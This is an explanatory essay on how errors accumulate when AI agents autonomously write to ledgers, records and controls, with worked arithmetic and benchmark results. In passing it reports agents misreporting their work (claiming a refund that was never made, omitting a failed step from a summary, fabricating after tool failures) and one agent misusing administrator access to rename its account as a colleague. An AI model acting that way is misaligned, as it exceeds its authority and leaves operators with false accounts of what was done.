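# Error compounding and acceptable error rates when AI agents write to records and controls

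## What is an autonomous write, and when is it wrong?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps. The model decides what to do next and acts by calling tools, such as a search function, a database connection or a payments interface. There is no agreed definition, but this one is close to the one in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator.

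Some of those tools change things. For example, an agent in a company's accounts-payable office, which receives and pays suppliers' invoices, can match an invoice to its purchase order, post an entry to the ledger and schedule the payment. Suppose it makes 2,000 such changes per working day, or 500,000 a year, and nobody looks at most of them before they take effect. How many wrong changes are acceptable depends on what counts as a change and what counts as wrong, and neither is quite obvious.

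### Reading, drafting and writing

A write is an action that changes a stored record, moves money or alters a control setting. It is autonomous if it takes effect without a person checking it first. Reading retrieves information without changing it, and a draft has no effect until a person or another program acts on it.

| System | Reading | Drafting | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Look up what the company owes a supplier | Prepare an entry for an accountant to post | Post the entry |
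| Customer database | Find a delivery address | Suggest a corrected address to a clerk | Replace the address |
| Patient record | List current medicines | Prepare a note for a doctor to sign | Add a penicillin allergy to the chart |
| Plant controller | Read a reactor's temperature | Recommend a lower setpoint to the operator | Lower the setpoint |

(A setpoint is the target value that a control system tries to hold.)

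*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) presents a test suite for agents that work in office software such as Slack and Google Calendar. The suite treats each service as a set of database tables and reduces every change to an insertion, an update or a deletion.

An action is a write if it changes stored state, whatever the tool's name suggests. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's author label it as read-only, but the label is only a hint, so a badly made or malicious tool can carry it and still delete files. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that even a query using SELECT, the ordinary database command for reading, may not be a read, because functions inside the query can change stored state.

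### The kinds of wrong write

A write is wrong if it leaves a record or control in a state it should not be in, regardless of how well the agent reasoned or whether anyone notices. A lucky guess at the correct account code is not a wrong write, but an entry based on a forged invoice is, even if the agent reasoned carefully.

The simplest kind of wrong write is a wrong value in the right record, such as a $1,450 invoice entered in the ledger as $1,540. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report subtler cases in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, for which they set agents to work in a simulated company and compared its databases before and after. One agent was asked to create an incident ticket in the category "software". It entered the right caller, priority and assignee, but the ticket was saved under the system's default category, "inquiry-help". In another case, the agent had to link a help article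 to an incident as "applied", meaning that the article had solved the problem. It used the wrong parameter name, so the system ignored the parameter and the link defaulted to "suggested".

A write can also put correct content in the wrong record, as when two suppliers have similar names and the agent credits the wrong one. One agent in the same simulated company was told to update incident INC_051. It searched with a function that expected a different kind of identifier, found nothing and concluded that the incident did not exist. It then created a new incident, INC_101, with the details meant for INC_051.

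Duplicate writes usually start with a lost reply. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a timeout after dispatch, in which the server has carried out the action, or begun to, but the response never reaches the agent. If the action was a payment, the agent reasonably assumes it failed and tries again, and the supplier is paid twice. Some operations are idempotent, meaning they can be repeated harmlessly, such as setting an address to the same value twice. Repeating others is harmful. The problem is a little worse with agents than with ordinary software, because the model composes the second request afresh. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the retry may therefore differ from the original. The receiving system may then not recognise it as a repeat.

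Omissions also count as errors, because the record ends up in a state it should not be in even though the agent wrote nothing. The error rate should therefore be based on the number of writes that were due, which may exceed the number made. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, while the database has no record of either. An omission can also be partial. An action with several parts can stop halfway, so that the ledger shows an invoice as paid but the agent never sent the bank an instruction to pay.

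An out-of-scope change is one that nobody asked for or that the agent had no authority to make. IMDA rightly separates unauthorised actions from erroneous ones, because an agent can carry out an unauthorised change without error. For example, Wang and colleagues analyse a run in a simulated software company where the agent needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else, spent 81 turns waiting for an answer, and never restored the account's name.

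Finally, an otherwise correct change can come at the wrong time. For example, the agent might pay a supplier before the goods arrive, or act on a balance that another program has changed since the agent read it.

Safety engineers in industry arrived at a similar list by a different route. Thomas (2020), in teaching slides on a hazard-analysis method called STPA, sorts unsafe control actions by whether the controller fails to provide a needed action, provides a harmful one, acts too early, too late or out of order, or stops too soon. Stopping too soon matters for a valve that must stay open for some time, but it is the only category with no real counterpart in a ledger, because an entry is complete as soon as it posts.

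### Failed tasks, wrong writes and harm

People often run these three together, and a good deal of confusion follows.

An agent can fail a task without writing any wrong values. In one run by Yu and colleagues, the instructions named two people and then referred to "the former". The agent took this for a name, searched the directory for a user called "Former Former", found nobody and stopped without creating any of the required records. An operator would count the missing records as omissions if nobody picked the job up again, but the agent had reported that the work was undone.

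An agent can complete its task and still make a wrong write. For example, it might rebook an airline passenger correctly but also change another passenger's seat. Whether it passes depends on what the test checks. According to Pysklo and colleagues, the well-known benchmark τ-bench, which simulates retail and airline customer service, compares the database with the intended result but does not check whether unrelated records have changed. In their own test, any change that the task doesn't explain counts as a side effect, and the agent fails. The share of tasks an agent completes is therefore not the share of its writes that are right, and converting one into the other requires knowing how many writes each task involves and what the test checked.

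A wrong write does not always cause harm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides the steps that can lead to harm into faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the system's service departs from correct service.

In the accounts-payable office, the agent's instructions might assume that dates put the month first, while a British supplier puts the day first. That assumption is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as the supplier's invoices carry dates such as 25/04, which can be read only one way. Then an invoice arrives that is due on 03/04, meaning 3 April. The agent records the due date as 4 March, and the wrong date in the ledger is an error. When the payment program uses that date, the company pays 30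 days early, which is a failure.

Whether an event counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, one component's failure is a fault for the next component. The agent's job is to deliver correct entries, so a wrong entry is a failure of the agent. For the ledger that receives the entry, the same event is an external fault that causes an error in the ledger's state. An AI engineer can therefore call a wrong write a failure while an accountant calls it an error, and both are right.

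Many errors never lead to failures. Nobody may ever need the wrong entry, or a later one may overwrite it. If the British supplier cancels the invoice, the bad date does no harm, but it was still a wrong write.

A system can also do exactly what its specification demands and still give an unacceptable result, because the specification was bad. An agent instructed to apply last year's tax rate will write wrong entries, and no inspection of the agent would reveal the fault, because it lies in the instructions. Disputes about whether an entry is wrong at all are often about cases like this.

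### Why silent errors matter most

A silent error is a wrong write that produces no failure message and looks like success. Silent errors are common among wrong writes because a database can check only some properties of an entry. It can usually tell that the amount is a number, the supplier exists and the date is real. But it has no access to the invoice, so if an agent enters $1,540 for a $1,450 invoice, the database accepts the entry and returns a success message. That message confirms only that the database stored what it received. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the information agents keep for themselves, which can pass an integrity check because it is intact and still be wrong.

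The database rejects malformed entries with an error message but accepts plausible ones, even when they are wrong. The wrong values that remain in the record are therefore mostly ones that looked correct.

A loud error at least offers a chance of repair. In another run from the simulated company, an agent tried to create a meeting and gave an email address where the calendar system expected the identifier "alice-primary". The system returned an error saying that no such calendar existed. The fix was simple, but the agent moved on to its remaining work and left the meeting out of its closing summary. This made a loud error silent for anyone reading the summary. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) uses the term "silent amplification" for a closely related process, in which a tool's undisclosed limitation spreads through the layers of a system.

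*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) states that later steps can recover from an openly reported failure but not from a silent fabrication. That is probably too strong for ledgers, since an unpaid supplier will eventually complain. But the complaint may come months later, and in the meantime other programs and people treat the entry as fact. Silent errors also don't appear in failure logs, so an operator who counts error messages will miss them.

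Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean that a system delivers nothing at all. Recent work on agents uses the phrase in almost the opposite sense. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) applies it to a response that carries a success status but doesn't answer the request, such as when a tool ignores a write. The closest older terms for a silent error are "unsignaled failure", for the event, and "latent error", for the wrong state that remains undetected afterwards.

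### What makes one wrong write worse than another

Severity is the loss or harm that one wrong write causes if nobody corrects it in time. It can vary enormously even between edits to a single database field. Charging $90 of stationery to the wrong department slightly distorts a report, while deleting a penicillin allergy from a patient's chart may kill the patient. Avižienis and colleagues define the two ends of the severity scale by comparing the harm from a failure with the benefit of correct service. The harm from a minor failure is similar in size to that benefit, and the harm from a catastrophic failure is orders of magnitude greater, or beyond comparison.

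Reversibility is the extent to which a later action can restore the previous state. A clerk can retype a customer's old address if someone still knows it. Deleting a database destroys the information needed to restore it, unless someone copied it first. *CoAgent* (2026) lists external emails and executed payments among the operations that have no inverse. The best available remedy for a mistaken payment is a compensating action, a new write that offsets the old one, such as a refund, which depends on the recipient's cooperation. Severity is a separate question because, as Waghmare and Sufi note, an action that allows compensation can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

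The third property, which gets less attention than the other two, is the number of later actions that read the record. A typo in a comment field may never be read. But in an example from IMDA, an agent invents an inventory number, and later steps order far too much or too little as a result. With the mistaken incident INC_101, later agents updated a personnel case, sent an email, scheduled a meeting and linked an article without trouble, all for the wrong incident. A plant controller reads its setpoint continually, so a wrong one begins to affect the process almost at once.

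The number of readers can matter more than anything else about a write. Suppose the accounts-payable agent enters the wrong bank account for a supplier that the company pays every week, and nobody notices for ten weeks. Correcting that one field takes a minute, but by then ten payments have gone to the wrong account, each matching the supplier's record. The one fault has produced eleven wrong writes, ten of which only a refund can offset.

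## How do small error rates add up over many writes?

The per-write error rate, p, is the probability that a single write is wrong. If an agent makes n writes, p determines both the chance that all n are right and the average number that will be wrong. People often quote the chance that all are right when they need the average number of errors.

Suppose each write has probability p of being wrong. If errors are independent, so that an error in one write doesn't change the odds of an error in any other, then by the product rule all n writes are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected number of wrong writes, meaning the average over many runs of n writes, is np.

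The accounts-payable agent makes 2,000 writes per working day and works 250 days a year. If p is 0.1%, the chance of a day without errors is 0.999^2000, or about 14%. The other 86% of days contain at least one wrong write. The expected number of wrong writes is 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 a day, or 500 a year.

| Per-write error rate | Wrong writes per day | Wrong writes per year | Days with at least one |
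|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 5,000 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 500 | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 50 | 18% |
| 0.001% | 0.02 | 5 | 2% |

The last two columns don't change in proportion. Cutting p from 1% to 0.1% removes 4,500 wrong writes a year, but a manager who tracked only error-free days would still see errors on most days. At very low rates, the number of wrong writes nearly equals the number of days with errors, because a day almost never contains more than one. The chance of avoiding errors also depends on the length of the period. At 0.001%, a day is 98% likely to be error-free, but the chance of an error-free year is below 1%.

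### Chains and separate records

The product rule comes from machines in which every part has to work. According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), Robert Lusser derived it during the Second World War, after the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed despite their high-quality parts. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces the underlying theory to Eric Pieruschka, though engineers sometimes call the formula Lusser's law.

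Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, applied the rule to American missiles. A missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works about 60% of the time. With 300 such components, it works only 5% of the time. He also calculated that for a 50-component missile to fail only 5% of the time, each component can fail only about once in a thousand times.

Some of the agent's tasks succeed only if every write is correct. Suppose that closing the month's books takes 300 writes, and any wrong write makes the final balance wrong. At an error rate of p = 0.1% per write, the chance of a correct balance is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The 26% chance of failure matters more than the number of errors, because a failed close with one wrong write is about as bad as one with three.

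In most of the agent's work, however, one error does not undo the rest. If it pays 400 suppliers and gets one payment wrong, the other 399 still have their money. Here the company needs to know how many payments will be wrong and what each will cost, so the expected number of errors is the right measure. Saying that the office has "an 86% chance of failure every day" would be true but misleading, because it gets 99.9% of its entries right.

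The chain version is much better known in arguments about AI, largely because of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token (a word or piece of a word) a language model writes has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded that such models are "doomed" without a major redesign. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether its assumptions hold for real systems, which can often check and repair their output.

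*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it without a mistake drops below a chosen level s. In the notation used here, that length is ln(s)/ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. With s at one half and p at 0.1%, the accounts-payable agent can make about 693 writes, roughly a third of a day's work. With p at 0.01%, it can make about 6,930, or three and a half days' work. Improving accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% therefore makes the error-free stretch ten times as long, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

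Units are easy to confuse when moving between the two measures. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies the product rule to business workflows and correctly finds that 99% accuracy per step leaves a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps. It then states that a 0.1% failure rate means thousands of errors per day for companies with millions of transactions a year, but that rate would produce thousands of errors per year.

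### How many wrong records are in the ledger today?

The expected number counts errors as they arrive. An accountant who wants to know how far to trust the ledger needs the number that are sitting in it undiscovered. Once arrivals and discoveries balance, that stock is the daily inflow of wrong writes multiplied by the mean number of days until someone finds and corrects them. At 2 wrong writes a day and a mean delay of 30 working days, the ledger contains about 60 wrong entries at any moment. (Queueing theorists know this as Little's law. It applies equally to customers in a shop.)

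Halving the time to detection therefore reduces the number of undetected errors at any given time as much as halving the error rate does, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors made.

The mean delay can be misleading, because a few slow discoveries contribute most of it. Suppose that reconciliation, the comparison of the ledger with an independent source such as a bank statement, finds 80% of wrong writes after an average of 10 working days. The other 20% surface only when a supplier complains or an auditor calls, after an average of 120. The overall mean is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 120, or 32 days, so at two wrong writes per working day the ledger holds an average of 64 wrong entries. Of these, 48 are errors that reconciliation misses, so they make up three quarters of the wrong entries in the ledger even though they are only 20% of wrong writes.

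Errors that nobody finds never reach this balance. If they make up 5% of all errors, the ledger gains one every ten working days, or 25 a year, for as long as the agent runs.

This measure also makes a newly installed agent look better than it is. In its first week, the agent can have accumulated at most a week's errors, and most of those will still be undiscovered, so a short list of known errors at that stage is very weak evidence about p.

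### When one wrong write causes others

A wrong record can also lead later steps to make more wrong writes. Let R be the average number of further wrong writes that each wrong write directly causes before someone corrects it. One original error then causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. The total, including the original error, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1.

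If R is 0.5, each original error results in 2 wrong writes, counting itself, so the agent's 500 original errors a year become 1,000 wrong writes. If R is 0.9, each results in 10, and the 500 become 5,000. If R is 1, each generation of errors is as large as the last, so the total grows without limit. If R is above 1, each generation is larger than the last. In practice, growth is limited because the agent makes only 2,000 writes a day and somebody would probably switch it off. The formula stops being useful once a large share of the records is already wrong.

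R has to be an average over all wrong writes, including the many that cause no further errors. In the supplier example, one wrong set of bank details led to ten misdirected payments, which caused no further errors. Eleven wrong writes therefore caused ten others, so R is 10/11, and 1/(1 − R) gives 11, the total number of wrong writes. Setting R at 10 because the first error caused ten more would wrongly predict that errors would multiply without limit.

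The multiplier applies only to original errors. An auditor's random sample of writes will include both original errors and the errors that result from them, so with p at 0.1% and R at 0.5, the auditor will measure an error rate of 0.2%. Multiplying that figure by 2 would count the resulting errors twice.

Detection time matters more when errors spread, because a wrong record can cause new errors until it is corrected. Suppose each uncorrected error causes another every 50 working days on average. If detection takes 10 days, R, the average number of new errors each error directly causes, is 0.2. The inflow then rises from 2 to 2.5 errors a day, and the stock is 25 wrong entries. If detection takes 40 days, R is 0.8, the inflow is 10 a day, and the stock is 400. Quadrupling the detection time therefore makes the stock sixteen times as large. At 50 days, R reaches 1 and the stock keeps growing.

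This is only arithmetic, and the rate of one in 50 days is invented. Still, it suggests that an operator who knows p but not how long errors stay in the ledger knows little about the ledger's state.

### When errors come together

Correlated errors share a cause. If the agent misreads British dates, it will misread them on every British invoice. This differs from propagation, in which one error causes the next.

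Correlation doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it does change how they are distributed over time. Let r be the correlation between errors in any two of a day's writes, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the writes are always right or wrong together. When p is 0.1%, even an r of 0.01 means that if one write is wrong, the chance that any other given write that day is also wrong rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

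The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. For n independent writes the variance of the number of errors is np(1 − p). Correlation adds a small amount for every pair of writes, and the total becomes

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

With 2,000 writes, the term in square brackets is 1 + 1,999 × 0.01, or about 21. The mean stays at 2, but the variance rises from about 2 to about 42, and the standard deviation from 1.4 to about 6.5. Even this weak correlation has a large effect because 2,000 writes form almost two million pairs.

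A count can't fall below zero, so a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 6.5 implies many quiet days and a few very bad ones. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model in which the underlying error rate varies from day to day, about 74% of days would have no wrong writes, compared with 14% if errors were independent. The remaining days would average between seven and eight wrong writes. About six days a year would have 20 or more, which would almost never happen with independent errors.

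When errors are correlated, a period without errors is poor evidence of a low error rate. If errors are independent and p is 0.1%, the chance of a five-day week without a wrong write is about 1 in 22,000, so an operator who sees one can reasonably conclude that p is lower. In the correlated model, more than one week in five has no wrong writes.

The variation in yearly errors also depends on how many writes the shared cause affects. If each day is independent of the others, good and bad days partly cancel out, and the yearly total, which averages 500, has a standard deviation of about 100. If the same small correlation links all 500,000 writes in the year, perhaps because a faulty instruction stays in place all year, the standard deviation is about 1,580. Most years would then have fewer errors than average, and an occasional year would have far more.

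Correlation between errors usually makes an error-free run of a chain more likely, because errors that occur together spoil fewer runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that for two components, the true chance that both succeed exceeds the product of their individual success rates by exactly their covariance, the amount by which they tend to succeed or fail together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one fails in 9.75% of runs. With the correlation measured in that paper, the figure drops to 8.3%, but the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.67%, which weakens any safeguard that relies on a second check or a vote among several agents.

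For longer chains, the benefit of positive correlation is guaranteed only under a condition called association, which is stronger than positive correlation between every pair of steps. Association rules out cases like one in the same paper, where every pair is positively correlated but the chance of at least one failure is 96%, compared with 87.5% under independence.

If a single error is enough to spoil a run, the errors that follow it don't reduce the chance of success any further. They do add to the number of wrong writes, which is a serious problem for a ledger. Some recent papers get the direction of correlation's effect on success wrong. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, calls the product rule an upper bound on an agent's success because errors are often correlated and can cascade. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, similarly cite positive correlation,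 meaning that a confused agent tends to stay confused, as one reason to expect reliability to fall disproportionately on longer tasks.

### What the formulas assume

The simple product rule assumes that p is constant, errors are independent and the agent never repairs a mistake. The expected number of errors is still np even if errors are correlated and some writes are far riskier than others, provided that p is the average error rate over all writes.

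However, that average can hide large differences between types of write. Suppose 1,900 of the agent's daily writes concern routine invoices, with an error rate of 0.01%, and 100 concern foreign-currency invoices, with an error rate of 1.81%. The average is still 0.1%, or 2 wrong writes a day, but about 90% of the errors come from 5% of the writes. If the company expands abroad and foreign-currency writes double to 200 while the total stays at 2,000, the agent makes 3.8 wrong writes a day, even though its error rate on each type of invoice hasn't changed.

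Miranda suggests that dropping any of the three assumptions makes the product rule's curve less steep. That is usually right for independence and recovery, but a changing p can make the curve steeper or less steep. If the error rate climbs as a task gets longer, a forecast based on the early steps will be too optimistic.

Recovery can matter more than either of the others. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If the agent never repairs contamination, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and about half of those are still contaminated. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing contamination at each step, about 60% survive, nearly all of them clean, even though errors enter at the same rate. These numbers are illustrative, not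 measured. Recovery also helps little with silent errors, because an agent can repair only what it notices.

Real agents depart from the product rule. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of dependent software requests, agents passed 74.4% of 20-part chains, while the rule predicted 41.4%. Part of that gap probably comes from how the test grades them.

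## Do AI errors accumulate as the simple formula predicts?

AI errors follow the product rule only roughly. In studies that compare short tasks with long ones, agents mostly do better on the long ones than the rule predicts from the short ones. But the error rate can climb during a single long session, and then the rule predicts too few errors.

### Repeated edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and Python code. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses reversible edits. In one case, the model splits the ledger of the non-profit Hack Club into a separate file for each expense category. A fresh session then receives the files with an instruction to merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original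 ledger, so the researchers measured the damage by comparing the returned ledger with the original. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions.

For each domain, a program breaks the document into its parts and scores how much of the original remains. In a recipe, for example, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%.

After 20 interactions, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost about 25% of the content on average. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Python files were the exception, and 17 of the 19 models returned them essentially intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 domains.

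Gemini scored 96.8 after the first round trip. If each of the ten round trips had preserved 96.8% of the remaining score, its final score would have been 100 × 0.968¹⁰, or about 72. It actually scored 80.9. The table repeats this calculation for four other models, and then for the chance of a serious failure.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 2 | Predicted by 20 | Measured by 20 |
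|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 49% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 77% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 78% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 | 18.5% | 87% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 | 14.9% | 80% | 71.5% |

The first comparison is loose because a content score measures how much content survived, not a probability. A score of 96.8 means that 96.8% of the content survived on average, which could reflect slight damage to every document or severe damage to a few. Multiplying such scores assumes that each round trip destroys the same fraction of the remaining content, and there is no particular reason why it should. Corrupting a line that is already corrupt does not lower the score further. Documents also differ in how much they lose. If half of them lost nothing and the other half lost 6.4%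 per round trip, the average after one round trip would be 96.8, but after ten it would be 76 instead of the 72 that multiplying gives.

The second comparison uses a real probability, the chance of a critical failure, which Laban and colleagues counted whenever a single round trip cut the score by 10 points or more. On this measure too, all 19 models did better over 20 interactions than the product rule predicts from their first round trip. Critical failures were rare but accounted for at least 80% of each model's damage, so a typical bad run consists of several nearly perfect round trips and one or two terrible ones. In the strongest models, most of the damage was content that remained but was wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, and deletions are easier to notice.

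In a longer test, GPT 5.4 still scored 58.7 after 100 interactions. If its score had kept falling at the rate of the first round trip, it would have ended at about 5. But the later edits repeated earlier ones, which may have made them less damaging. Scores also fell much further on longer documents. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

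The researchers later published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that does not measure task success, user satisfaction or a model's overall ability. The simple tools that some models received, which made their scores slightly worse, are also not representative of commercial systems, many of which check their own output. This is a fair point, and the absolute scores are probably out of date because the newest models tested date from about March 2026, so the shape of the decline is more useful here than its depth.

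### Closing the books

AccountingBench (2025) is closer to the work of the accounts-payable office. Penrose Labs tested whether popular models could close the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, using a year of its financial data and a certified accountant's work as the baseline. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the models failed.

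A widening gap between the agent's books and the accountant's doesn't show that the agent's per-write error rate has risen, because each month's closing balances become the next month's opening balances. Suppose an agent overstates the company's cash by $1,000 every month from January and nobody corrects it. By December the balance is overstated by $12,000, although the agent was no less accurate in December than in January. To find out whether the error rate had risen, someone would have to correct the books each month before the agent started on the next.

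### Do longer tasks fail faster than predicted?

Khanal and colleagues conclude that AI errors do accumulate as the simple formula predicts. They gave ten open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Each model attempted each task three times under two different control programs, for 23,392 runs in total. Under the simpler program, average success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, then rose slightly to 52.1% on longer tasks.

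To compare this with the product rule, they treated a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the rule predicts 33% on long tasks, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo, the rule predicts 28.6% on medium tasks, but it succeeded on 12.1%.

These two models are not typical. Eight of the ten did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 85% against a predicted 74%, and Mistral Small on 63% against a predicted 30%. Even Mistral Nemo beat its prediction, with 12% against 8%. On medium tasks, six models did worse than predicted and four did better, though some of the differences are too small to mean much. The multiplier also favours the paper's conclusion, because long tasks take a person at least six times as long as short ones. A larger multiplier would lower the predictions, and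 more of the models would beat them.

A deeper problem with using human time to measure length is that tasks that take a person the same time can require very different numbers of steps from an agent. A document-processing task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. On a measure that gives credit for partly finished tasks, the average software score fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the document-processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

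Longer tasks can also be harder from the start. With GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. An agent that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors, so the longer tasks probably had harder openings. Khanal and colleagues instead interpret the increase as a sign that one error leads to another.

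*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by lengthening the same task, either by inserting steps that no agent can skip or by joining several tasks into one. In more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude, the point at which agents broke down depended heavily on the type of work. An agent controlling a simulated robot might fail completely on a task with three steps, while web agents coped with a similar number. An operator therefore can't apply a decay curve from one kind of work to another. As tasks grew, bad planning and forgotten instructions caused a larger share of the failures.

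### The half-life of an agent

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fits METR's data on software and research tasks. The model assumes that the agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate therefore halves each time the task lengthens by the 50% horizon, which is why the horizon can be called a half-life. If the half-life is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h).

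This is the product rule applied to minutes instead of steps. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, another edition of the same essay, suggests that this is because a task is a series of steps, and failure at any of them could end the attempt.

The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails at a given point in a task, provided that it has got that far. In early 2026, Ord dropped the assumption that this rate is constant, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k). Here s sets the timescale and k determines how the hazard rate changes during the task. The rate falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was about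 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, which suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a very large one at the reliability a ledger needs. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours. With a constant hazard, it can complete tasks of almost nine minutes 99% of the time. With a Weibull curve and k at 0.6, that falls to about half a minute. Ord notes that a third curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He is surely right to conclude that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

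A later objection to the argument for a falling hazard is that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10% risk. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the surviving attempts are nearly all on easy tasks and the average risk is about 1.5%. The hazard appears to fall by almost three quarters without any agent becoming more reliable. The same effect probably explains part of the DELEGATE-52 result, because fragile documents would have their critical failures early and leave the sturdier ones.

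Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curve alone can't distinguish these explanations, and used repeated attempts at the same task to help tell them apart. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind, because the total risk is the same. Both short attempts succeed more often than the long one if the hazard rises during a task, because they avoid the riskier second hour, and less often if it falls.

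Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, with about 41,600 and 24,000 runs. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, all five of the most capable models, including o3 and GPT-5, showed signs of a rising hazard. The newer release gave a similar result for most of the strongest models, but the effect disappeared when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people doing the work. The test assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A rising hazard might also mean only that the difficulty of tasks for an agent increases faster than the time a person needs to do them.

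So the constant hazard remains a reasonable starting point, mainly because the evidence against it points in both directions.

### Errors that make further errors more likely

Task-level data like METR's can't show what happens inside a run. To study that, Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no planning or knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers judged each update separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit for that turn.

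Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell during the session, whereas the product rule assumes it stays constant.

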